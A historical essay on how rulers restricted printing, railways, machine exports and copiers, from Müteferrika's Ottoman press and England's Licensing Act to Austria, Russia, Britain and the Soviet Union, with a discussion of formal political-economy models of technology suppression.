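Muslims could buy imported Arabic books, but few did. The Medici press printed Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* in 1593. The French scholar Antoine Galland later saw a copy that an Istanbul bookseller had long failed to sell, although it was far cheaper than his manuscripts of the same work. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 copies of the Avicenna, 1,129 of a geography by al-Idrisi and 1,967 of the Euclid that carried Murad's decree. The Qur'an printed in Venice in 1537–1538 was full of errors, and Sabev thinks Ottoman officials probably destroyed the copies that reached their ports.

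### Müteferrika's press

İbrahim Müteferrika came from a Hungarian Protestant family in Transylvania and converted to Islam after becoming an Ottoman subject. He started by printing maps, which are much harder than text to copy accurately by hand. He made a woodblock of the Sea of Marmara in 1719 or 1720 and offered to produce larger maps if the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, ordered them. His map of the Black Sea, made a few years later, carries a note that he printed it "despite its opponents". His partner Said had seen French libraries and presses on his father's diplomatic mission to Paris. A Jewish printer named Yona supplied the printing skill.

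By 1726 they had printed the opening pages of an Arabic–Turkish dictionary without permission. Müteferrika then wrote a treatise on the advantages of printing and applied for a decree, a religious ruling, money and a fixed price for the dictionary. He argued that printing would make books cheaper and more accurate. He added that Christians were already selling badly printed Islamic works, and that Muslims should take over the trade before the Christians' printing improved. Sixteen senior religious scholars wrote endorsements, and the chief mufti ruled in his favour.

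The press was already running, so the decree of 1727 probably helped Müteferrika more as an advertisement than as a licence. He printed it at the front of the dictionary in 1729, along with the ruling and all sixteen endorsements. Sabev calls the decree the first known case of the Ottoman state giving a press permission in advance.

Some people did oppose the press. Ahmed III responded to objections from two men with an order, recently found by the historian Erhan Afyoncu, that declared it inappropriate to reproduce verses of the Qur'an in books. César de Saussure, who knew Müteferrika, wrote in 1732 that the calligraphers had come close to rioting, and that the founders calmed them by promising to print nothing without the mufti's permission. But Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that the scholars corrected texts at the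 press and later managed presses, while calligraphers helped design the printed page. After Müteferrika died, two former judges took over his business.

Between 1729 and 1742 Müteferrika printed 12,500 copies of seventeen works, an average of about 735 each. The judges printed only a second edition of the dictionary before the press closed. A government scribe who revived it in the 1780s lost money on his first books and agreed to print three more only if the state paid. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon writes that Müteferrika's environment was not ready for him and dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

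### Why Arabic-script printing came late

These weak sales suggest that the empire may have had few Muslim printers because printing made little money. Historians usually put literacy at 2 or 3 per cent even around 1800. Readers had manuscripts, which scholars and students copied for themselves, and a large network of libraries run by charitable foundations. Students at religious colleges were used to learning aloud from a teacher, who certified that they had understood a text, and a printed copy could not replace that certificate.

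Arabic type also cost more. The letters join, and most change shape according to their place in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. Howes compares a European type case about three feet wide, with around 150 compartments, to an early Ottoman one that reportedly measured eighteen feet and had some 900. The typesetter had to walk along it to find his letters. Readers who admired calligraphy thought printed Arabic ugly, and after seeing the European editions they expected it to be full of mistakes.

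A wish to protect copyists could also explain the delay in Ottoman printing, even without a decree against it, but estimates of their number are unreliable. Marsigli's figure of 90,000 in Istanbul would have been a large share of the city's population. İstanbul Tarihi cites figures of 80,000 for the whole empire and 6,000 for the capital. Even 6,000 would be enough to cause a grand vizier trouble. The Austrian ambassador Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq gave a religious reason in 1560. He wrote that the Turks readily copied Christian cannon but thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if they were printed.

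Sales after 1729 are an imperfect measure of demand, because the decree excluded religious books, which Muslim readers wanted most. The state lifted that exclusion in 1802. In the decade after 1831, six new presses produced 278 books, of which only 60 were religious, so secular titles could by then find readers. But by that time the state was ordering schoolbooks and official newspapers. Low literacy was also partly a result of the shortage of cheap books. Schwartz objects to asking why the Ottomans were late, because doing so assumes that Europe's timetable was the normal one. Her objection is a useful warning for historians of the book, but it does not answer whether rulers held printing back.

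### A model of when a ruler suppresses a technology

Coşgel and colleagues use a formal model to explain why the sultans who armed their infantry with muskets within decades of first meeting firearms did not sponsor printing for nearly three centuries. In their model, a ruler cares only about revenue. His subjects produce a surplus, S₀. He sets a tax rate, but evasion and collection costs leave him with a smaller fraction of the surplus, β₀. People evade less when they think he has a right to rule. Anyone who persuades them of that, such as a preacher, or frightens them into paying, such as a soldier, therefore raises his revenue.

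A new technology arrives, and θ stands for how much of it the ruler permits. At θ = 1 nobody uses it. Higher values mean more productive uses, up to a maximum θ*, and the surplus grows in proportion, to S₀θ. The technology also changes the ruler's legitimacy, which the model represents by multiplying his share by e^(γθ). If γ is positive, as with muskets in the hands of the sultan's soldiers, the technology makes taxes easier to collect. If γ is negative, it makes them harder to collect. Revenue is the surplus multiplied by the ruler's share of it:

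revenue = β₀ · S₀ · θ · e^(γθ)

Allowing a little more use changes revenue at the rate β₀S₀e^(γθ)(1 + γθ). The factor β₀S₀e^(γθ) is positive, so the sign depends on 1 + γθ. If γ is negative, revenue rises until θ reaches −1/γ and then falls. If −1/γ is above the maximum use, revenue rises throughout and the ruler permits everything. If −1/γ is below 1, revenue falls from the start and he suppresses the technology. If −1/γ is between 1 and the maximum, he permits use up to −1/γ and forbids the rest.

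If the maximum use is 4, the two thresholds are γ = −0.25 and γ = −1. The table shows revenue as a multiple of β₀S₀.

| γ | Turning point (−1/γ) | Revenue at θ = 1 | Revenue at θ = 2 | Revenue at θ = 4 | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.80 | allows free use |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.54 | sets a limit at θ = 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 | suppresses it |

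In the first row, printing damages the ruler's legitimacy, but he allows it because his smaller share comes from a surplus four times as large. In the second row, he gives up half of the possible surplus to protect his share. In the third row, his subjects get nothing from the invention.

Values can be compared meaningfully only within a row. In the model, θ = 1 means that nothing has changed, so the ruler's share there should be β₀ whatever γ is, but the formula gives β₀e^γ. Replacing θ with θ − 1 in the exponent would fix this. Each row would be multiplied by a constant, and every choice in the last column would stay the same.

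Enforcement also costs money, and the paper subtracts that cost from revenue. In the second row, the limit at θ = 2 earns the ruler 0.19 more than free use, so he is better off without the limit if policing it would cost more than that. The limit also earns him 0.13 more than complete suppression, but he will choose suppression if it is cheaper to police by more than 0.13, even though he would otherwise permit some uses. Coşgel and colleagues use this point to explain why the sultans would have banned a script, since an inspector can recognise Arabic type at a glance but has to read a book to know whether it is dangerous.

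They argue that γ was strongly negative in Istanbul because the sultan depended on religious scholars, whose authority came from teaching in person. One sixteenth-century chief mufti, for example, ruled that a tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully be up to half the crop. In western Europe, universities and independent cities had weakened the Church's hold on learning and politics well before Gutenberg, so kings had less to lose from printing. By the eighteenth century the Ottoman scholars had also lost much of their standing. Eleven families supplied half of the 58 chief muftis appointed between 1708 and 1839, and provincial notables were becoming more useful to the sultan. These changes would have moved γ towards zero and made Müteferrika's press acceptable.

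The mechanism is similar to the political replacement effect, in which an innovation makes a ruler more likely to lose power, except that here the ruler stays in power but collects less tax.

### The model without a ban

If no sultan banned printing, the model's third row loses its main example. Coşgel and colleagues reply that some severe restriction must still have existed. They point out that the decree of 1727 promised to unveil printing "like a bride" and never hide it again, and that every book printed in Arabic script before the eighteenth century came from abroad. Pearse, who doubts the decrees against printing, also thinks there was a ban in practice.

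Neither piece of evidence is strong. The bride is a flourish in a very ornate document, and the lack of local books could also mean that nobody thought they would sell. Nobody has measured γ, either. The paper infers that printing threatened the sultan's legitimacy partly from his restricting it, then uses the threat to explain the restriction. Without independent evidence of a restriction, the argument has very little support.

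A narrower version of the argument is still plausible. The decree of 1727 allowed printing but excluded the subjects that religious scholars taught. This looks like the model's second row, with the sultan permitting the uses that helped him and restricting those that might have lost him the scholars' support. Müteferrika collected sixteen endorsements, so he evidently thought their support mattered. But Jonas Otter, who knew him in the 1730s, thought the real purpose of the exclusion was to keep some work for the copyists. If Otter was right, the exclusion protected the copyists' incomes and may have had nothing to do with legitimacy.

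There is no sign that restricting print kept any sultan in power. Rebels angry about war taxes and food prices overthrew Ahmed III in September 1730, a year after the first book appeared. They left the press alone, and it kept printing under Ahmed's successor.

### The Stationers' Company

Coşgel and colleagues think European rulers mostly permitted printing and regulated it. England is a well-documented example, and its rulers found an inexpensive way to enforce their rules.

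In May 1557 Queen Mary and her husband Philip, citing seditious and heretical books, gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. Only members of the Company and holders of a royal patent were allowed to print in England. The Company's officers could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller in the kingdom, seize or burn illegal books, and jail anyone who printed without authority or obstructed a search. Mary was a Catholic who wanted to stop Protestant books. Her Protestant sister Elizabeth succeeded her in 1558 and confirmed the charter in 1559, because the Company could use the same powers against Catholic books.

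The Stationers wanted these powers for business reasons. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, and patents gave some members the same right over whole classes of profitable books, such as catechisms or law books. Unlicensed and pirated books were both printed in secret, so a search for one could turn up the other. In the model's terms, the guild took over much of the cost of enforcement, and readers paid for it through the price of books.

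A separate system required books to be approved before printing. Henry VIII had required a licence for books in English in 1538. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court made up of councillors and judges, put licensing mainly in the hands of the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London. The court also confined printing to London, except for one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. A second decree in 1637 cut the number of master printers in London to twenty. Bishops read the manuscripts, and the guild limited the number of presses that could be used to print without their approval.

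The guild put more effort into catching pirates than into suppressing sedition, because pirates took its members' income, while a seditious pamphlet might be making a member rich. Sir Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, made this complaint to the government in 1663. He argued that Stationers were among the worst offenders and could not be trusted to search one another's shops. He wanted the job for himself, and the Crown gave it to him later that year. As with the guild, it rewarded him with a monopoly, in his case the sole right to publish news.

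### Getting round the rules

The Company could not protect even its most valuable titles. In 1582 the printer Roger Ward admitted printing 10,000 copies of an elementary reading book and catechism for which another man held the patent. John Wolfe, a member of the Fishmongers' Company, openly printed books that other men held the rights to until the Stationers made him a member and gave him a share of the trade. A few years later he was working for them as an officer, searching for illegal presses.

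Political and religious opponents were harder to win over. In 1588 and 1589 a group of Puritans printed seven satires against the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate, moving their press from one country house to another. Officials caught the printers near Manchester, but by then most of the tracts were in circulation. Other opponents sent their manuscripts to Dutch printers and smuggled the books home. Coşgel and colleagues cite Harold Love's finding that subversive writing in England circulated largely in handwritten copies long after printing arrived. Licensing made such writing slower and more expensive to spread, but it did not stop people from reading it.

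The number of presses was just as hard to control. L'Estrange counted about sixty printing houses in London in 1663, when the law allowed twenty master printers. That October he raided John Twyn's shop before dawn and found him printing a book that defended the people's right to execute a king. Twyn would not name the author, and the government had him hanged, drawn and quartered.

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and licensing collapsed with it. The number of surviving titles rose from under a thousand in 1640 to about four thousand in 1642, which is the clearest evidence of how much the system had been holding back. The political crisis created much of the demand, however, so the end of licensing doesn't account for the whole increase. Parliament soon found the freedom inconvenient, and after the Stationers petitioned for help, it brought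 back licensing in 1643 and restored their powers of search. John Milton attacked the new order the next year in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he published without a licence.

### A law with an expiry date

After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament put the old system into a statute. The Licensing Act of 1662 required every book to be licensed and entered in the Stationers' register. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and the bishops or their chaplains licensed most of the rest. Authors could not appeal to a court, though modern law often requires licensing schemes to allow this. The king's messengers and the Company's officers could search houses on suspicion.

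The Act was to last only two years. Parliament renewed it in 1664 and twice in 1665, the last time until the end of the first session of the next Parliament. Charles II then kept the same Parliament until 1679, so nobody had to vote on the Act again for more than thirteen years. When a new Parliament met, it tried to exclude his Catholic brother James from the succession. Charles cut the session short, so the Licensing Act expired during the worst crisis of his reign, and opposition newspapers appeared at once. The judges advised him that he could ban unlicensed news by royal prerogative, and he prosecuted printers for libel.

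James II took the throne anyway in 1685, and a friendly Parliament revived the Act for seven years. In 1688 William of Orange invaded with an army and a printed declaration of his reasons. Dutch printers had produced tens of thousands of copies for his agents to spread through England. James lost his throne within weeks, although he had a licensing system, a limit on the number of printers and a guild with powers of search.

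William kept the Act, but it was becoming an embarrassment. In January 1693 the licenser, Edmund Bohun, approved a pamphlet that described William and Mary as conquerors. The Commons ordered the hangman to burn it, and Bohun lost his post. When the Act came up for renewal that winter, eleven members of the House of Lords recorded a protest that it put learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and, perhaps, ignorant Licenser" and created monopolies. Parliament renewed it for one more year and then until the end of the next session.

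During this interval, around the end of 1694, the philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum that went through the Act clause by clause. He argued that people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and should answer for it afterwards if it broke the law. He compared gagging a man in case he spoke sedition to chaining his hands in case he hit someone. He also thought the ban on "offensive" books was so vague that it covered anything the government of the day disliked. In place of licensing, he proposed that every book carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would be responsible for the contents unless he produced the author.

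Much of the memorandum is about money. The Company claimed exclusive rights over Latin authors who had been dead for more than a thousand years, and used them to keep out better and cheaper Dutch editions. Locke wrote that this harmed scholars and the country and benefited only "a lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". He suggested that rights in a book should end fifty or seventy years after the author's death or the first printing.

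Locke's friend Edward Clarke sat in the Commons. In February 1695 the House left the Licensing Act off its list of expiring laws to renew, but the Lords put it back. In April Clarke brought the Lords the Commons' reasons for refusing to renew it. These closely followed Locke's practical complaints about the Stationers' monopoly, unlimited fees for licensers, imported books stuck at the custom house, and searches of private homes. Macaulay noted in his *History of England* that the Commons had said nothing about whether a free press was good in principle. The Lords gave way, and the Act expired at the end of the session in May.

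The Licensing Act lapsed in 1695 because it had an expiry clause. The Lords still wanted licensing and could have blocked the repeal of a permanent Act, but renewing this one required a majority in both houses, so the Commons could end it alone. Many of the Act's opponents did not want an unregulated press. The Commons had been working on a replacement bill that would have kept some controls, but ran out of time. An expiry clause is a weak safeguard while the government has a friendly legislature, as the long gap after 1665 shows, but a strong one once the two houses disagree.

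Over the next ten years, several attempts to restore licensing failed. Three new newspapers began publishing in London in 1695, and printers set up in Bristol and other provincial towns. The Stationers asked Parliament to protect their property, and in 1710 it passed a copyright act that gave authors and publishers exclusive rights in new books for fourteen years. A second term was possible if the author was still alive. Anyone could hold these rights, including people outside the Company, and holders had no duty to police other people's opinions.

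The government instead taxed newspapers and pamphlets from 1712 and continued to prosecute authors and printers after publication. In 1719 it hanged John Matthews, a young London printer, for a pamphlet supporting the son of James II.

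## Machines and railways in Austria, Russia and Britain, 1719 to 1850

The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that manufacturing output in Europe and North America grew more than tenfold between 1830 and 1913. Britain and the United States industrialised quickly, while Russia, Austria-Hungary and Spain lagged behind. The lag is puzzling because a ruler can collect more tax from a richer country. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains it with a model in which new technology can make a ruler easier to overthrow.

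### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

Acemoglu and Robinson call this added danger the political replacement effect, and suggest three ways it could arise. New industries may enrich people outside the elite, who then use the money to gain power. A ruler who keeps his troops in the regions he knows are rebellious may also have to spread them more thinly after a big economic change, because he no longer knows where trouble will start. Finally, a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to existing conditions, and may not be suited to new ones.

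Those who gain from a new technology could in theory pay the ruler to accept it. But once he has lost power he can't make them keep paying, so he has no reason to trust the offer. If he expects to stay in power, he can tax them himself and doesn't need the offer. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore think that elites block technology mainly because they fear losing power, and that losing income matters much less. Their best example is the British landed aristocracy, which accepted industry even though it hurt land values. Frieden and Silve's account of China's railways conflicts with this view, because in it the elite was protecting its income.

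In the model, a country produces output A, and a new technology would raise this to αA at no cost. The ruler decides whether to allow the technology. Chance then determines the cost of replacing him, and the citizens decide whether to keep him. A new ruler always adopts the technology.

The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ, so a low μ means strong political competition. A second number, γ, is at least 1 and measures how much of that advantage the new technology would destroy. If he allows the technology, his chance of staying in power is ½ + μ. If he blocks it, the chance is ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens know that a successor would bring in the technology, which gives them a reason to remove him. Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1.

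Holding office is worth α times as much with the new technology, so the ruler allows it if

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Suppose the technology adds 10 per cent to output (α = 1.1) and blocking it doubles the ruler's advantage (γ = 2). The table compares three rulers, with the value of holding office under the old technology set to 1.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he allows it | Chance of survival if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
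|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (weak) | 55% | 50% | 0.605 | 0.50 | allows |
| 0.25 (middling) | 75% | 90% | 0.825 | 0.90 | blocks |
| 0.45 (strong) | 95% | 100% | 1.045 | 1.00 | allows |

The weak ruler has almost no advantage to protect, and his subjects are more likely to throw him out if he refuses them the technology than if he allows it. The strong ruler takes a small extra risk for a 10 per cent gain. The middling ruler is fairly safe as long as nothing changes, and giving up 15 points of safety for 10 per cent more revenue would leave him worse off. With these numbers, any ruler with a μ between about 0.17 and 0.41 blocks the technology. The middling ruler would allow it if it added more than about 14 per cent to his revenue.

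### Estates and foreign armies

Rulers and nobles often have income that doesn't grow with industry, such as rents and labour dues from their estates, and they lose that too if they fall from power. Suppose the technology adds 15 per cent, just enough for the middling ruler to allow it, since allowing it is worth 0.75 × 1.15, or 0.86, and blocking it is worth 0.85. If he also has an estate income worth half his taxes, then, counting only the next period, allowing is worth 0.75 × 1.65, or 1.24, and blocking is worth 0.85 × 1.5, or 1.28, so he blocks. A better-educated workforce makes him more likely to allow the technology, because it makes industry more valuable compared with the estates.

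A foreign enemy makes blocking a technology more dangerous, because a more productive country can defend itself better. Suppose the middling ruler with the 10 per cent technology has an 80 per cent chance of escaping conquest if he blocks it and an 88 per cent chance if he allows it. Blocking is then worth 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.720, and allowing is worth 0.825 × 0.88, or 0.726, so he now slightly prefers to allow it.

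Acemoglu and Robinson consider the elite's hold on power weak in the nineteenth-century United States, where politicians had to compete for votes. They consider it strong in Britain, where the House of Lords protected landowners, and in Germany after the 1850s, once landowners had allied with industrialists. They place Austria and Russia in the middle, with large estate incomes.

Nobody has measured μ or γ for any of these countries, so it is easy to choose values that fit what happened. The Ottoman and Chinese elites look secure, so the model seems to predict that they would welcome industry. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that γ was high there and that these elites were less secure than they looked. Either explanation could be true, but a model this flexible can fit almost any case. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail*, a critical essay on a later book by the same two economists,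 quotes a similar complaint by Boldrin, Levine and Modica that the book risks classifying institutions by how the countries turned out.

### Austria under Francis I

Francis I came to the throne in 1792, during the French Revolution, and feared a repeat of it until his death in 1835. According to the historian Herman Freudenberger, whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite, high officials in the 1790s opposed large enterprises and wanted to keep the population on the land because they expected factory workers to spread revolutionary ideas. The historian Jerome Blum wrote that Francis refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

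Acemoglu and Robinson take Francis's remark from a 1943 work by Blum, published more than a century after the refusal. They also quote a line about Austrians seeing railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". That line comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, writing in 1970, and not from an official.

Other evidence supports the refusal itself. *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a short history of the Habsburg railways, reports that Francis turned down the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application because he saw a danger to absolutism and the monarchy. The police worried about keeping track of travellers, and postal workers about their jobs.

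But Francis allowed at least one railway. In September 1824, according to History of Railroad's *Second Railway in Continental Europe*, he gave Franz Anton von Gerstner the exclusive right to build a wood and iron line from the Danube to Budweis in Bohemia. Gerstner's father had proposed a horse-drawn railway in the area in 1808. Acemoglu and Robinson are therefore wrong that Austria's first railway had to wait until Francis died, unless they mean only steam railways.

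Francis's ban on steam railways can't have put Austria far behind its neighbours. According to History of Railroad, the first steam passenger railway on the Continent was a Belgian line completed in 1835, the year he died. The next emperor, Ferdinand I, approved Rothschild's plan, and by 1847 trains could run as far as Ostrau and Oderberg, on the way to Prussia. Prince Metternich, who had led the government under Francis, was still in office.

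Other limits lasted longer, including a general ban on secret societies. Under this ban, almost any organisation needed the emperor's permission, according to Cvrcek's *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?* In 1843 a decree turned this into a standard system of concessions that covered businesses as well as clubs and charities. Investors who wanted to pool their money for a railway, canal or mine needed a concession, which gave officials a veto over new companies. A good deal of industry still developed. *On the Industrial History of Austria*, from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, cites coal mining and textiles in Moravia and heavy industry in Bohemia. It also praises the early development of the polytechnic schools in Vienna and Prague, which it dates to 1815.

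### Did the Austrian economy take off after 1848?

A revolution in March 1848 ended Metternich's long rule. The new emperor, Franz Joseph, had restored absolute rule by the end of 1851, but he kept several reforms, including the abolition of peasants' forced labour. Acemoglu and Robinson say that Austria industrialised rapidly after the revolution weakened the political barriers. If those barriers had been the main obstacle to industry, growth should have picked up in those years.

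Most specialists since the 1980s have found no such change. John Komlos reconstructed industrial and mining output and saw no break in the trend around the middle of the century. David Good concluded that ending forced labour brought a single modest gain. Acemoglu and Robinson take a quotation from Good's book by the historian Eduard März, who dated Austria's industrial age from the 1850s. But März belonged to an earlier generation that did not have these figures.

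Cvrcek searched 259 yearly series from 1815 to 1875 for sudden changes. Like Komlos, he found no clear break in production, prices or living standards, but he did find clear breaks in technical education and publishing. The number of technical secondary schools rose from 9 in 1850 to 31 in 1860. Scientific and technical periodicals published roughly three times as many issues in the late 1850s as in the late 1840s, even though a new press law restored some censorship in 1852. Polytechnic enrolment did not jump, so the change mostly affected the kind of people who maintain machines and keep accounts.

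He then compared these changes with surveys of steam engines in Bohemia in 1841, 1847, 1851 and 1863. Steam power spread fastest in the districts that gained most from the new schools and freer information. His method accounts for lasting differences between districts, but it works less well if the towns that asked for technical schools were about to industrialise anyway.

If Cvrcek is right, Metternich's government slowed the spread of the steam engine mainly through censorship and a classical school curriculum, both meant to keep public order. He doesn't think Austria's institutions were especially predatory, since the country had a modern civil code and a fairly honest administration. If so, a government could hold back a technology without banning it, or even thinking about it, by restricting what its subjects read and learned. This is still compatible with the replacement effect, because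 the government imposed the restrictions out of fear of revolution.

Austria's restrictions don't appear to have helped the dynasty. Revolution still broke out in 1848, after a rise in food prices that Cvrcek thinks intensified the unrest. Franz Joseph's government then promoted industry and stayed in power. Acemoglu and Robinson list 1848 among the external threats that changed rulers' minds, but the revolutionaries were the emperor's own subjects.

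### Russia before and after the Crimean War

Nicholas I became tsar in 1825 and began his reign by putting down a revolt by army officers. The modern historian Paul Gregory, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, summarizes official thinking as a fear that industry would gather revolutionary workers in cities, railways would let them move around, and education would create opposition. The finance minister, Count Egor Kankrin, supposedly rejected railways because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Acemoglu and Robinson give no source for the remark and misspell his name as "Krankin".

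They also say that Russia built only one railway line during Nicholas's reign, but it built two. Gerstner, the engineer who held the Austrian concession, built a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoe Selo that opened in 1837. In 1842 Nicholas ordered a much longer line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which opened in 1851. Two lines are very few for a country that size, but a tsar determined to keep railways out would be unlikely to have ordered one between his two largest cities. His government was slow and selective about railways, and low traffic and high costs may explain some of the delay.

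In the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, Russia lost to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire on its own territory. Nicholas died during the war, and his son Alexander II started a large railway-building programme, introduced western-style courts, gave local government more power and freed the serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson think he acted defensively, because defeat had shown that backward technology left Russia open to attack.

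The model can explain this in two ways. Defeat may have raised the tsar's estimate of the foreign threat, or it may have weakened him at home, which would move him from the table's middling row towards its weak one. Acemoglu and Robinson mention both. The first explanation seems more natural, but Russia had powerful neighbours throughout Nicholas's reign, so by the model's logic he should have wanted railways earlier. He may have overestimated his army until the defeat.

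There is little evidence that holding back industry helped the tsars keep power. Nicholas I died on the throne, but no known rebellion failed because Russia lacked railways or factories. It is much easier to see how that lack hurt Russia in the Crimean War. Still, his officials had reason to worry about factory workers. Acemoglu and Robinson link later industrial growth to the strikes of 1902 and 1903 and the revolution of 1905, which endangered Nicholas's great-grandson half a century after the Crimean War.

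### Britain's ban on emigrating craftsmen

Britain's rulers let factories spread at home but tried to keep foreigners from copying them. A law of 1696 had already restricted exports of textile machinery, and in 1719 Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled workers for foreign countries. It worried first about ironworkers and watchmakers, and later mostly about textiles. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists several further Acts between 1750 and 1799. They covered tools and machines for textiles, metalwork, paper, glass, pottery and leather, and the last extended the ban on recruitment to coal miners.

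France went on acquiring British workers, machines and methods despite the Act of 1719, according to the publisher's summary of *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of Anglo-French rivalry. France's best-known agent was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he worked for the French government for several decades, collecting samples and tools and persuading English workmen to bring their skills to France.

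Individual craftsmen could leave England by lying. Jeremy found few documented cases, but one is that of Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools. American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave. He answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, that the man who imposes an oath makes it, "not he who for convenience takes it". The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

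In 1824 a committee of the House of Commons concluded that many able craftsmen had left Britain despite the ban on their emigration, and that no law could stop a determined one. Its resolutions, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, add that the ban kept some craftsmen abroad who wanted to come home but wrongly believed they would be punished. Workers also resented a law that stopped them from selling their labour in the best market, while richer people could leave and take their capital with them. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

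### Machines and the tools that made them

The ban on exporting machines lasted another nineteen years because cloth manufacturers wanted it. They feared foreign competition, and during the boom of 1824 and 1825 they also feared that foreign orders would drive up the price of machines at home. The machine-makers wanted to sell abroad. In 1826 the radical MP Joseph Hume presented petitions from Manchester machine-makers and their workmen, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*. The petitioners said that foreigners were in the town hiring English craftsmen, and had said they would stop if they were allowed to buy the machines.

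William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, chose a compromise. The Board could license exports of heavy machines, which contained a lot of raw material, but would try to block exports of light, modern ones whose value lay in their design. By 1841 British firms could freely export steam engines and most tools. They needed a licence to export machines that prepared fibre for spinning, and could not legally export the spinning machines themselves.

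The MPs who called for an inquiry in February 1841 thought the legal distinction between tools and machines made little sense. In the debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, James Emerson Tennent of Belfast said that "tools" now included planing machines twenty to thirty feet long, which made the parts for other machines. He also described a machine that he understood to be legally a tool. It made the brushes for combing cotton by cutting wire, bending it and pushing it through leather, and it repeated each step 300 times a minute. Twentieth-century export controls ran into the same problem with machine tools.

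Smuggling was routine, and the machine-makers put the usual premium at 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machines, 10 to 25 per cent for small ones and 25 per cent for a complete cotton mill. One exporter boasted that he had sent out 500 spiral cutters for finishing woollen cloth by labelling them "chaff cutters". Another told an official that his machine would leave within 24 hours with or without a licence.

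British customs officers had trouble telling a banned machine from a permitted one, especially when it was in pieces. According to the August 1843 speech introducing the bill to repeal the export ban, in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, officers could seize only certain parts, which were useless without the rest. Often nobody else wanted them, so the owner bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. One witness claimed he could export Edinburgh Castle by such methods.

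The same speech included an estimate of what the ban was still worth to British cloth-makers. Foreign-made machines of equal quality cost 20 to 30 per cent more than British ones. Transport and import duties would use up most of that difference, so a foreign buyer would save only 5 to 10 per cent on each machine. Machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the cost of the cloth. Repeal would therefore cut the cost of foreign cloth by between a quarter and a half of one per cent.

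Repeal passed later that month as part of a customs bill. In the Lords debate, also in Hansard, Earl Stanhope said the government contradicted itself by claiming both that the ban stopped nothing and that ending it would greatly increase sales. The contradiction is less serious than he made it sound, because a 25 per cent smuggling premium could discourage many buyers without stopping a determined one. He thought the ban could work if machine-makers had to tell officials who their customers were.

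### How much delay did the bans cause?

Historians don't give a simple figure in years for the effect of British law. Jeremy concluded in a 1977 article that enforcement became less and less possible. His book *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* covers an earlier period and explains when and how manufacturers around Philadelphia acquired British machines between 1770 and 1820. He attributes the transfer to market forces, technical constraints, and efforts to help or hinder it. British law was one of the hindrances, and it would be difficult to separate its effect from the others.

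Prices from the 1840s suggest that by then the ban worked like a tax on foreign mills. Tennent cited a new linen mill at Ghent that had cost about £8 per spindle, when better machinery cost £5 or less in Belfast. The ban explains only part of that gap, because iron and coal also cost more in Belgium. The figures are also weak evidence about the eighteenth century, when a country needed skilled British workers to copy a machine and the law still forbade them to emigrate.

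Critics argued that the ban helped Britain's rivals. Hume told the Commons in 1826, according to Hansard, that it forced other states to make machines for themselves. Tennent saw the results in Berlin in 1840, where an institute displayed British textile machines, some of which combined two or more English patents in a way that British law prevented at home. These men wanted the law changed, and Belgium or Prussia would probably have developed machine-making eventually without the ban. But the ban protected their new workshops from legal British competition, while British tools and workmen could legally go abroad to equip them. The Earl of Dalhousie told the Lords that by 1843 Belgium was exporting machines to Britain's colonies.

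## Copiers, typewriters and foreign broadcasts in the Soviet bloc, 1953 to 1989

The communists who took power in Russia in 1917 wanted to build factories and railways quickly, but within weeks they also brought back censorship. By the 1970s a censor had to approve everything printed on a Soviet press, even candy wrappers. Photocopiers were useful to any research institute, but anyone who could get to one could copy a banned book, bypassing the censor.

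### Fridkin's machine

Vladimir Fridkin graduated in physics from Moscow State University in 1952. He was Jewish, and in Stalin's last years research institutes turned him away once they saw the nationality in his passport. A friend of his father's gave him a job at a small institute for the printing industry, where he built a dry copying machine in 1953. He told this story at 85 in a Moscow interview, *Oral-History* (Lang, 2015).

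The institute's director was so impressed that he invited a minister to see the machine. The government soon set up a factory in Chisinau to make copiers and a research institute in Vilnius to develop them. When Fridkin moved to the Institute of Crystallography in 1955, he took his machine with him. The institute displayed new foreign journals every week, and colleagues came to his room to copy articles to read at home.

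Then a woman from the office that supervised secret work told him to give up the machine, because someone might use it to copy banned writing while he was out. He thought of asking the institute's director for help but decided the director was too busy. The institute destroyed the copier and threw it out. Some of the women at the institute saved its shiny selenium film and used it as a mirror in their restroom.

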